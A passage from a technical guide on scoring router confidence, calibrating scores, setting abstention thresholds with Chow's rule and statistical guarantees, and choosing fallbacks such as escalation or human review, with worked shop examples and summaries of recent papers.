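The logit table suggests that a score that detects ambiguous requests may miss unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. Kalita and Singh's results allow a partial check. They used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each score detected wrong labels on ordinary test images. They also measured how well it detected house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs, which fit none of the ten labels.

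| Score | AUROC, wrong labels | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.920 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency under six alterations | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Share of alterations that kept the label | 0.781 | 0.684 | 0.725 |

All three scores were worse at detecting images with no right label than at detecting errors. The top probability's performance fell most on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images than house numbers do. The top probability still came first in every column, so this table doesn't show that the two tasks need different scores.

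The specialised scores didn't beat the top probability by much, if at all. Energy was practically the same, at 0.889 on house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-100, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.889 and 0.801. A consistency score that used only added noise did better on house numbers, at 0.910, but not on CIFAR-100, at 0.846.

A second comparison found a clearer difference. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, using the same network design throughout, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. A single ordinary model was highly competitive at withholding likely errors, but ensembles of separately trained models clearly beat it at detecting images very different from ImageNet. However, they used a measure of total uncertainty for the first task and one aimed at lack of knowledge for the second, so the result reflects a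 change of score as well as task.

These studies suggest that the top probability is a sensible starting point for a router, and that an ensemble is worth the extra computation mainly when very unfamiliar requests are common. A developer can also use one score for ambiguity and another for unfamiliarity, with a rule for combining them. But none of this evidence comes from text.

### Changing the numbers without changing the order

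Suppose the shop's router sends the four requests below to shipping, which is right for two of them. Its average confidence is 0.88, far above its accuracy of 50%. The developer corrects this overconfidence with Platt scaling, which replaces each score s with 1 / [1 + exp(−(as + b))]. Here a is 12 and b is −10.6.

| Request | Is shipping right? | Score | Corrected score | Error rate if the router accepts this row and those above |
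|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | Yes | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0% |
| "Is your shipping department hiring?" | No | 0.95 | 0.69 | 50% |
| "My parcel has been on holiday longer than I have" | Yes | 0.85 | 0.40 | 33% |
| "Book me a dentist appointment" | No | 0.74 | 0.15 | 50% |

The average score is now 0.51, close to the true accuracy, but the last column is the same for both scores. A threshold of 0.90 on the old score accepts the same two requests as a threshold of 0.55 on the new one. Because a is positive, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change which requests the router accepts at a given coverage, or how many of them are errors. For the same reason, recalibration failed to fix Lee's retrieval gate. A score that ranked the joke above the jobs question would cut the error rate at 50% coverage from 50% to zero.

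Temperature scaling, the other common correction, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With two routes, this never changes how requests rank by top probability. With three or more it can, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains. Suppose one request's top logit exceeds the other two by 4 and 20, and another request's exceeds them by 5 and 5. Their top probabilities are 0.982 and 0.987. With T set to 2, they become 0.881 and 0.859, which reverses their order. Such reversals rarely matter in practice. In Kalita and Singh's tests on the linear classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling.

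Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real scores with a perfect ranking, which puts every right choice above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a router that chooses correctly 85% of the time could reach 85% coverage without an error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy would be 85/90, or 94.4%. They trace the gap between this ideal and real classifiers to several causes, including inherently ambiguous inputs, a weak classifier, small samples and poor ranking. A monotone correction can't fix poor ranking because it keeps the scores in the same order. In their experiments, only corrections that also used the input's features substantially improved the ranking.

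Developers therefore need to measure calibration and discrimination separately. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a small set of labelled examples is enough to fit a correction.

### Asking a language model, or reading its probabilities

A router built on a language model can output a confidence score along with its answer. It can also answer several times, and the share of answers that agree serves as the score. Both methods work through an ordinary text interface. If developers can read the model's token probabilities, they can instead compute a score for every label.

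*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these methods on eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five datasets each have between 3 and 151 labels and cover banking questions, the CLINC150 intents, newsgroup topics, sentiment and fact-checking. The models were given no examples to learn from.

Cook and Song score a label of several tokens by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, including the token that ends the answer. A softmax then converts these totals into scores that sum to 1 across the labels. This avoids the distortion caused by comparing only first tokens. In the earlier example, where the decoder wrongly favoured "shipping", the complete answers "billing" and "shipping" had probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, so billing scores 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80. But the softmax still discards the remaining 0.75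 of the probability, some of which belonged to a refusal, so this score can also be high when no route fits.

The table shows averages for nine of the models and excludes the two small Llama 3.2 models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Source of the score | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole label | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
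| Token probabilities, averaged over the tokens where labels diverge | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether its answer is correct | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage, given after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence on a five-step verbal scale, given after the label | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |

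Across all the variants, scores based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated answers. The verbal scale, which runs from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", was the best calibrated on average. But it has only five values, so many requests tie and no threshold can separate them.

Repeated answers probably produce ties too. Cook and Song sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities. For the dentist request, with its logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0, that setting would raise shipping's probability from 0.74 to 0.94. All ten answers would then be "shipping" about half the time, giving a confidence of 100%.

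Some combinations of model and method did better than the averages. With the second method in the table, Qwen 3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.793 and a calibration error of only 0.053, so token probabilities can do well on both measures. Scoring only the tokens where labels diverge also cut the number of decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the three largest label sets. Replacing each label with a letter takes even less compute and ranks answers about as well, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

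Cook and Song's AUROC measures how well a score ranks right labels above wrong ones, not how well it detects out-of-scope requests. CLINC150 has an out-of-scope label, but a model that chooses it correctly is counted as right, as with any other label. An AUROC of 0.76 is therefore no evidence that the score would be low when the shop's router sends the dentist request to shipping. Cook and Song also used one English prompt for each combination of method and dataset, and other wordings might change the results.

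### A trained confidence token

Instead of asking a model about its confidence, developers can train it to report when it is likely to be wrong. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, call their version Self-REF. It adds two new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident", and works in three steps:

1. The model answers a set of training questions. A program adds the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one.
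2. The developers fine-tune the model on these examples. They exclude the text of the wrong answers from the training signal, so that the model learns to mark its mistakes without learning to repeat them.
3. When the model answers a new question, the score is P(confident) / [P(confident) + P(unconfident)].

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, the score is 0.75.

Chuang and colleagues used the score to decide which questions a small model should send to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On MMLU, the exam collection, the 8-billion-parameter version had to send 39% of questions for the pair to match the large model's accuracy. It had to send 90% when the score came from the answer probabilities of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and 100% when it came from stated confidence.

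Results for another small model, Mistral 7B, show that calibration may matter little here. On MMLU, Self-REF had the worst calibration error of the five methods (0.369) but needed to pass on the fewest questions (70%). Stated confidence had the best calibration error (0.126) but had to pass on every question. Part of that difference may come from fine-tuning, which can improve a model's answers as well as its scores, so the fairer comparison is again with the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities, which needed to pass on 95%.

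In a second test, closer to a router's problem, Chuang and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions. Self-REF was better than all four alternatives at identifying these questions, even though it wasn't trained on any like them. It also made mistakes, assigning high confidence to a wrong answer about processor design and low confidence to a right one about English history.

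The score also depends on its training data. When Chuang and colleagues trained it on OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, and tested it on MMLU, they described the loss as slight. That is fair for Mistral, which had to hand off 75% of questions instead of 70%. But Llama had to hand off 70% instead of 39%, so the small model could keep only 30% of questions, down from 61%.

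## Setting the threshold: costs, error limits and guarantees

A score ranks requests from safest to riskiest, and the router abstains on those past a threshold. A developer can calculate the threshold from how harmful errors and abstentions are, or choose it to meet a limit on either errors or abstentions.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a misrouted request costs the shop 20, counting the delayed parcel and the apology, and it costs 2 for a person to review a withheld request. If the router has a probability p of being wrong about a request, routing it costs 20p on average. Abstaining costs 2 whatever p is, so it is cheaper when 20p is greater than 2, or when p is above 10%. In general, the router should abstain when

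p > cost of abstaining / cost of an error

C. K. Chow set out this rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it.

The calculation assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they send 5% of requests to the wrong place, at a cost of 20 each, abstaining costs 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3, and the limit rises to 15%. A cheaper fallback lowers the limit. If the shop could settle the matter by asking the customer a question, at a cost of 0.5, the router should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%.

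Chow's rule needs a probability, so the router's score must be calibrated, which isn't necessary for ranking requests. A router that gives a score of 0.90 to requests it gets right only 60% of the time would accept them at an average cost of 8 each, although withholding them would cost only 2 each. The developer can recalibrate the score before applying the rule, or calculate the total cost at each candidate threshold on a set of labelled requests and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The second method works even with badly calibrated scores, provided that they rank requests well.

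Errors may also differ in cost. Suppose a request has a 60% chance of belonging to shipping and a 40% chance of belonging to billing. The shipping agent acts at once, so sending it a billing request costs 20. The billing agent only opens a case, so sending it a shipping request costs 4. Choosing shipping then costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, and choosing billing costs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so billing is the better route even though it is less likely to be right. Abstaining is better than either if it costs less than 2.4.

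### Three ways to state the goal

An error and an abstention can be hard to weigh against each other, for example when the error loses a customer's trust and the abstention takes five minutes of an employee's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two goals that don't require a numerical penalty for abstention. One is to cover as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk below a limit. The other is to minimize selective risk while covering at least a given share of inputs.

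They prove that if the true probabilities are known, all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, and only the threshold differs. The classifier accepts every input whose expected loss is below the threshold and rejects those above it. If many inputs fall exactly on the threshold, it may have to accept some of them at random.

To see how much it can differ, suppose 100 requests arrive at the shop. The router has a 1% chance of error on each of 60 requests, 10% on each of another 20, and 30% on each of the last 20. An error costs 20 and an abstention costs 3.

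| Goal | Requests that the router accepts | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route everything | All | 100% | 8.6% | 172 |
| Lowest cost | The 1% and 10% groups | 80% | 3.3% | 112 |
| Highest coverage with at most 5% errors | The 1% and 10% groups, and 28% of the 30% group | 85.6% | 5.0% | 129 |
| Lowest risk with at least 70% coverage | The 1% group and half of the 10% group | 70% | 2.3% | 122 |

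With a 5% limit on errors, the router accepts some requests that have a 30% chance of going wrong, because the 60 easy requests bring the average error rate down. Each of those risky requests costs 6 to route and 3 to withhold, so the shop loses money by using its full error allowance.

An organization that can estimate its costs should therefore use them to set the threshold. A limit on errors makes more sense when a contract or regulator imposes one, and a coverage target makes sense when the review team can handle only 30 of every 100 requests. For these two goals, the score only has to rank requests by their true risk.

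### When none of the routes may be right

In Chow's rule, p is the total probability of error, including the chance that no route is right. A softmax score doesn't account for that chance. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives a rule that does. The paper's "out-of-distribution" inputs have no correct label, so for a router they are out-of-scope inputs.

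The router compares the average cost of routing a request with the average cost of declining it, counting both possibilities. Dividing by the probability that the request is in scope gives the rule. The router should accept when

r + (cost of routing an out-of-scope request − cost of declining one) × o ≤ cost of declining an in-scope request

Here r is the expected cost of an error if the request is in scope, and o is the odds that it is out of scope. The odds are π/(1 − π) × g, where π is the out-of-scope share of all traffic and g is how many times more common this input is among out-of-scope requests than among in-scope ones.

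Suppose the softmax gives a request a probability of 0.926 for shipping. If the request is in scope, the chance of error is 7.4%, so r is 0.074 × 20 = 1.48. That is below the review cost of 2, so Chow's rule would accept the request if the developer treated the softmax output as the true probability that shipping is correct. Now suppose that routing an out-of-scope request also costs 20 and declining one also costs 2. The left-hand side becomes 1.48 + 18 × o, which passes 2 when o, the odds that the request is out of scope, reaches 0.029. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 2.8%, above which abstaining has the lower expected cost.

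With these costs, that is the point where the total chance of error reaches 10%. The combined rule is useful when the costs differ. If an out-of-scope request could trigger a payment that costs 200 to undo, the router should abstain once the chance that the request is out of scope reaches 0.26%.

The share of out-of-scope traffic also matters. If it rises from 5% to 20%, the odds that any given message is out of scope become 4.75 times as high, even though the message and the router haven't changed. Franc and colleagues also give a version of the rule that doesn't need this share or the costs. The developer sets the minimum share of in-scope inputs to accept and the maximum share of out-of-scope inputs to accept. Within those limits, the rule minimises errors among the accepted in-scope inputs. The best score is again a weighted sum of r and g.

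In their test on synthetic data, each method had to accept at least 70% of in-scope inputs and at most 20% of out-of-scope inputs. A score based only on g met both limits with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted in-scope inputs, and the best weighted sum reduced that to 13.3%. A score based only on the risk of error couldn't meet both limits. These error rates leave out accepted out-of-scope inputs, so they understate selective risk as a router's owner would count it. The theorem also assumes that r and g are known exactly, whereas a router has only estimates of both. Still, it gives developers a principled way to combine a score for ambiguity with one for unfamiliarity, by using a weighted sum instead of giving each score its own cut-off.

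### How many correct requests prove a limit

Suppose the shop picks a threshold and tests it on fresh labelled requests. The router accepts 59 of them and gets all 59 right. If its true error rate on accepted requests were 5%, the chance of getting 59 correct in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The shop can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

In general, if b is the error limit and δ is the permitted chance of a false claim, the developer needs m accepted requests without an error, where (1 − b)ᵐ ≤ δ. A 1% limit requires 299 such requests. These numbers count only accepted requests, so at 80% coverage the shop would have to label about 74 requests for the first claim and 374 for the second.

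A few errors don't rule out a claim, but they do make it more expensive. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an exact bound that allows for them. If the router makes k errors on m accepted items, the upper bound on its error rate is the value of b for which

sum over j = 0 to k of (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. With no errors, it reduces to the formula above. To support a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the shop needs 93 accepted requests if one of them is wrong and 124 if two are.

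The 95% applies to the test procedure. If many shops each tested one threshold in this way, at most about 1 in 20 of those with a true error rate above 5% would pass by luck. The 95% doesn't mean that the router is 95% likely to be right about a particular request, or that every kind of request meets the limit. If 90% of accepted requests concern shipping and have a 3% error rate, and the other 10% concern returns and have a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is 4.7%, which is still within the 5% limit.

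### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A developer will usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage. Suppose 20 candidates all have true error rates just above the limit, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests use the same labelled requests, so they aren't independent, but the chance of a false claim can still be well above 5%.

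Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a separate hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the error rate at this threshold is above the limit, and the developer keeps only the thresholds for which the data reject it. There are two simple ways to keep the overall chance of a false claim at 5%:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test must pass at 0.25%, so the shop needs 117 accepted requests without an error instead of 59.
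- Fixed-sequence testing tries the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. A false claim can occur only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, and that has at most a 5% chance.

The second method usually needs less data, but it can stop at the first threshold without approving any. If the strictest threshold accepts only 20 of the labelled requests, even a perfect record isn't enough to approve it, because a router with a 5% error rate would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all 20 right. The developer should therefore start with a threshold that is likely to accept enough requests, and has to choose it without looking at the test data.

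Once several thresholds have passed, the developer can choose any of them. The method also works with two settings at once, such as one threshold for a gate and another for the router behind it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search, which tests few thresholds. It starts in the middle of the ranked examples, then moves to a more lenient threshold after each success and a stricter one after each failure. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, so each test is allotted a thirteenth of δ. They tried it on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that was 93.5% accurate, using the top softmax probability as the score and requiring 99.9% confidence.

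| Error limit | Coverage on new images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

All four limits held on the new images, and coverage was high for such a simple score. But the network was already accurate, and every test image belonged to one of its ten classes.

A router with a certified error rate may still not be useful, because it might accept almost nothing. The preprint *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) jointly certifies an upper limit on selective risk and lower limits on coverage and utility. Utility adds a value for each accepted input and subtracts a cost for each abstention. If no setting meets the limits on risk and coverage, the procedure returns "infeasible", which is more helpful than a misleading threshold.

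Yu and Liu's method needs more data than the simpler test. By its formulas, a shop that tests 20 thresholds and covers 80% of requests without any errors would need about 650 labelled requests to certify a 5% limit. With the Bonferroni version of the simpler test, the shop would need about 147, but could certify only the error rate. Some of the difference arises because Yu and Liu's method can also handle losses that aren't simply right or wrong.

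The paper tests the method on image tasks, not on routers. On a task that labels every part of a photograph, with a 10% limit on average pixel error, the method certified a median coverage of 22.1%, while a standard bound certified none. The standard bound did better on a second task of this kind, which had too few examples to satisfy the theory. The highest coverage in the paper, about 83% on ImageNet, came from letting the classifier return a wide set of possible labels, which a router that must pick one destination can't do.

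### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets with a guarantee. Suppose the shop has 99 labelled requests. For each one, the developer subtracts the probability the router gave to the correct route from 1. To include the correct route 90% of the time, the developer sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.80, the prediction set for a new request contains every route with a probability of at least 0.20.

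With the logits given earlier, the ambiguous refund request has a probability of 0.49 for shipping and 0.49 for billing, so the set contains both. A router could respond by asking the customer a question. The dentist request has probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and its set contains only shipping, so it looks like an easy case. Like the softmax, the method assumes that one of the listed routes is correct.

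*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the prediction set to choose between two language models. An ordinary model computes a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. If the prediction set contains one option, the ordinary model's answer stands. Otherwise the question goes to a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps and costs more. In practice, the router checks whether the second most likely option's probability is above a cut-off.

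They compared this with sending every question to the reasoning model, using two pairs of models and six question sets. Accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points in all twelve cases, and the router used 6% to 23% fewer output tokens. With the Qwen pair, for instance, accuracy on elementary mathematics fell from 93.4% to 92.4%, with 22.8% fewer tokens. A plain threshold of 0.7 on the top probability did almost as well, with 92.1% accuracy and 20.8% fewer tokens.

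The conformal guarantee is that the sets will contain the right answer for, say, 90% of all questions. It doesn't limit the error rate on the questions the router accepts. Out of 100 questions, 10 sets may miss the right answer. If the router accepts only the 50 questions whose sets contain a single option, all 10 misses could be among them, an error rate of 20%. Su and colleagues also choose this percentage by looking at the set sizes on the test questions, but the guarantee applies to a percentage fixed beforehand.

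### A model router with an error limit

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, directly target the error rate among routed questions. Their router sends each question either to Mixtral-8x7B or to a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much. Both models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them. A logistic regression uses an embedding of the question (a list of numbers representing its content) to estimate whether Mixtral is safe to use. Mixtral counts as unsafe only when it would be wrong and GPT-4 would be right. The violation rate is the share of questions sent to Mixtral for which it is unsafe.

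They used 7,450 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 14,042 exam questions from MMLU. They trained the gate on 55% of each set and used 15% to pick a threshold with the exact bound, at 90% confidence. For comparison, they also tried a fixed threshold of 0.5 and what they describe as standard practice, which is to pick the most lenient threshold that meets the limit on a separate validation set.

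| Questions and limit | Choice of threshold | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Exact bound | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Validation set | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 35.4% |
| MMLU, 20% | Exact bound | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU, 20% | Validation set | 92.6% | 19.6% |
| MMLU, 20% | Fixed at 0.5 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

On GSM8K, the usual method exceeded the limit, while the exact bound stayed within it but with much lower coverage. Uddin and Bauer also varied the limit from 5% to 50% and report that the violation rate with the exact bound stayed near or below it throughout, while the usual method exceeded it on GSM8K at around 20% and 30%. All these results come from a single random split of the data, so they illustrate the method more than they test a claim about 90% confidence.

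The guarantee is also weaker than the title suggests. The search treats every score in the calibration data as a candidate threshold, more than a thousand in all, and takes the lowest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried. Uddin and Bauer justify this by observing that the violation rate fell or stayed level at over 99% of the steps up to the chosen threshold. That is a reasonable sign, but the guarantee still relies on an assumption about the data. They mention fixed-sequence testing as a stricter alternative that doesn't need that assumption.

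The limits of 20% and 30% are lenient, but the gate could have done little better. Sending every GSM8K question to Mixtral gives a violation rate of 35.4%, and cutting coverage by 63% lowered it only to 28.0%. The gate's AUROC was 0.578 on GSM8K and 0.678 on MMLU. A developer can use a guarantee to judge how good the accepted decisions are, but the guarantee can't improve the ranking used to select them.

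A formula in the paper shows in advance whether a limit is realistic. If a share s of all decisions would be right and the limit is α, then at some threshold the gate must accept right decisions more readily than wrong ones, by a factor of at least

(1 − s)(1 − α) / (s × α)

For GSM8K with a 30% limit, the factor is 1.28. With a 5% limit it would be 10.4, far more than such a weak gate can achieve. A shop router that chooses correctly 85% of the time needs a factor of 3.35 to reach a 5% limit, so if it accepts 90% of the requests it would route correctly, it can accept at most 27% of those it would misroute.

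### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that new requests come from the same source, and in the same mix, as the labelled ones. They can fail when customers, products or routes change after the test.

A guarantee can also be wrong from the first day if the labelled sample leaves out part of the traffic. Developers often have plenty of examples for each route but few that belong to no route. Suppose the shop certifies a threshold using only in-scope requests, and the router accepts 85% of them with a 3% error rate. In real traffic, 10% of requests are out of scope, and the router accepts half of those. Out of every 100 requests, it accepts 76.5 in-scope requests, with 2.3 errors, and 5 out-of-scope requests, all of them errors. The true selective risk is 9%, three times the rate in the test. The labelled sample should be a random draw from real requests, so that it can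 include kinds nobody would have thought to collect.

The developer must also keep that sample separate from the data used to build the router. If the developer used the same requests to train the score or choose which thresholds to try, the test will tend to make the router look better than it is.

### Leaving the threshold to a prompt

If the router is a language model, a developer could write the costs into the prompt instead of setting a threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such instructions. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to state its confidence. They varied λ up to 100.

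A model with confidence c gains c − (1 − c)λ points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with a cost of 1 for abstaining and 1 + λ for an error, both measured against a right answer. The shop's costs of 2 and 20 correspond to λ = 9, which requires 90% confidence. A penalty of λ = 100 requires about 99%.

The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and the even harder Humanity's Last Exam. Raising the penalty had almost no effect on how often they abstained. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. A second prompt, which told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

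Wang and colleagues then applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule themselves to each model's stated confidence, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored better. With scores divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

All ten scores were still below zero, though, and always abstaining would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence on these questions was far too high, with average calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Much of the improvement probably came from answering less often. GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest average stated confidence, scored closest to zero. On GPQA Diamond, where calibration was mostly better, the rule brought most scores close to zero at the same penalties, and three slightly above it.

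The experiment may understate how much a prompt can make models more cautious. Both prompts also included "Provide your best answer", which encourages answering, and neither gave the required confidence as a number. A prompt that said "choose a route only if you are at least 90% sure" might work better. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and they were answering exam questions rather than routing. Even so, a developer can't assume that telling a model that mistakes have serious consequences will make it more cautious.

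It is safer to have the model produce a score and let ordinary code compare it with a threshold. If the cost of a misroute doubles, the developer can change only the threshold and know what effect that will have. Unless the scores are well calibrated, the developer should set the threshold using labelled requests rather than the formula.

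## What the system does after the router abstains

Abstention is useful only if the fallback handles the withheld requests better than the router would have. The comparison has to use only those requests, because they tend to be difficult, and a person or model with an excellent overall record may do badly on them.

In an earlier example, the shop's router withheld its choice on 20 of 100 requests. It would have routed 12 of those correctly, and the other 8 were out of scope. If each misrouted request costs 20, acting on all the withheld choices would have cost 8 × 20 = 160. The table compares this with the four fallbacks, including two versions of the stronger model. The figures are invented.

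| Fallback | Price of using it | What still goes wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | 0.5 per question | 2 answers lead to a wrong route | 50 |
| Call a stronger model that can decline | 1 per call | It misroutes 1 request | 40 |
| Call a stronger model that must pick one of the same three routes | 1 per call | It misroutes all 8 out-of-scope requests | 180 |
| Hand over to a person | 2 per review | The person misroutes 1 request | 60 |
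| Stop and tell the customer that the shop can't help | Nothing | 12 customers get a wrong refusal, at 5 each | 60 |

The stronger model with the same three routes costs more than no abstention, because the shop pays for 20 extra calls and still sends the dentist request to shipping. A clarifying question can also lack a correct option. "Is this about shipping, billing or returns?" gives the customer who wants a dentist no correct answer, so the question needs a "something else" option.

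The ranking of the other fallbacks depends on which requests the router declines to route. If 19 of the 20 requests were out of scope, stopping would incur a total penalty of only 5 and would be the best choice.

### When a stronger model is worth calling

A stronger model can help with a request that is hard to interpret but has a clear answer. If a message like "Refund me for the parcel that never came" doesn't contain enough information to choose a route, a stronger model can't help much.

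Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn this difference into a decision rule. A cheap model has three options. It can use its own prediction, pass the input to an expensive "oracle", or abstain. The paper calls the second option routing, but "escalating" is clearer here. The expected costs are:

- using the prediction: irreducible loss + reducible loss
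- escalating: irreducible loss + the price of the call
- abstaining: a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule

The irreducible loss is what even the oracle would lose, because the input leaves the answer uncertain. The reducible loss is the extra amount that the cheap model loses by predicting less well than the oracle. Escalating removes only the reducible loss, so it beats the cheap prediction only when that loss is greater than the price of the call. Comparing all three costs gives these regions:

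| Reducible loss | Other condition | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| Below the price of a call | Total loss is below the cost of abstaining | Use the prediction |
| Below the price of a call | Total loss is above the cost of abstaining | Abstain |
| Above the price of a call | Irreducible loss plus the price of a call is below the cost of abstaining | Escalate |
| Above the price of a call | Irreducible loss plus the price of a call is above the cost of abstaining | Abstain |

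Suppose the shop's router assigns a confidence of 0.50 to both the refund request and the joke about the parcel's holiday, and misroutes half of the requests of each kind. As before, a misroute costs 20, a call to the stronger model costs 1 and a review costs 2.

When the shop shows the refund request to its clerks, half choose billing and half choose shipping. An oracle that knew this would still be wrong half the time, so the irreducible loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the reducible loss is zero. For jokes like the one about the parcel, 98% of clerks agree on a route. The oracle would be wrong 2% of the time, so the irreducible loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and the reducible loss is 9.6.

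| Action | Cost for the refund request | Cost for the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Use the router's choice | 10 | 10 |
| Escalate | 11 | 1.4 |
| Abstain | 2 | 2 |

The shop should withhold the refund request and escalate the joke. A confidence threshold can't treat them differently, because both requests have the same score.

The result for the joke also depends on an almost perfect oracle. If a real model got 10% of such jokes wrong, escalating would cost 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and review would be cheaper. At these prices, escalation is worthwhile only if the stronger model is wrong on fewer than 5% of the requests it receives.

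### Why one label per request is not enough

The router can't calculate these losses without evidence of how the clerks would answer. If the shop has only one label for each past request, refund requests and jokes look identical, since the label matches the router's choice half the time in both. Two labels per request show the difference, because two clerks agree on half of the refund requests but on about 96% of the jokes.

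Peale and colleagues therefore require a calibration set in which several people have labelled each input independently. They sort the inputs into bins, usually by predicted class and confidence, and record how the labels vary within each bin. For a new input, they look up its bin, estimate the two losses and choose the cheapest action. The shop could change its prices without retraining anything, because they are used only in the last step.

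The formal condition, higher-order calibration, goes beyond ordinary calibration by requiring the estimated mixture of label distributions to match the real one. This distinguishes a bin of requests that each divide the clerks from a bin of clear requests with different answers. If the estimated mixture is within ε of the real one on a standard distance measure, and no error has a loss greater than B, the average extra loss is at most B × ε compared with the best rule that treats all requests with the same prediction alike. With B = 20 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1 per request.

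If the router assigns the joke and the refund request to the same route with the same confidence, they fall into the same bin. Suppose the bin contains equal numbers of each kind. Escalating everything in it costs 6.2 per request on average and abstaining costs 2, so the shop would send both kinds to review. To separate them, the shop needs bins based on something else, such as a feature of the message that indicates missing information.

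Labels are also expensive. Having five clerks label each of 5,000 requests would take 25,000 labels, and even five per request can be too few. If clerks are evenly divided between two labels, the best choice has a 50% error rate, but a sample of five always has a majority, so the estimated error averages 31%. Some of the irreducible loss then looks reducible, which can lead the system to escalate requests needlessly. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction for small samples but didn't use it in their experiments, one of which had only five labels per input.

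### Where separating the losses helped

The method clearly beat escalation by total uncertainty on synthetic data, where Peale and colleagues controlled how ambiguous each input was. They had 100 labels for each of 5,000 calibration inputs. The simpler method wasted oracle calls on ambiguous inputs whose predictions the oracle couldn't improve.

Peale and colleagues then tested the method on three real datasets. CIFAR-10H has at least 47 human labels for each photograph. SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, has 5 labels per pair, and ChaosNLI, a relabelled set of such pairs, has 100. The new method did much better than escalating by total uncertainty when the cheap model was badly calibrated, but most of that advantage disappeared after ordinary recalibration. They attribute most of the gain to the poor calibration. In the recalibrated models, inputs with high total loss also tended to have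 high reducible loss, so both methods escalated much the same inputs.

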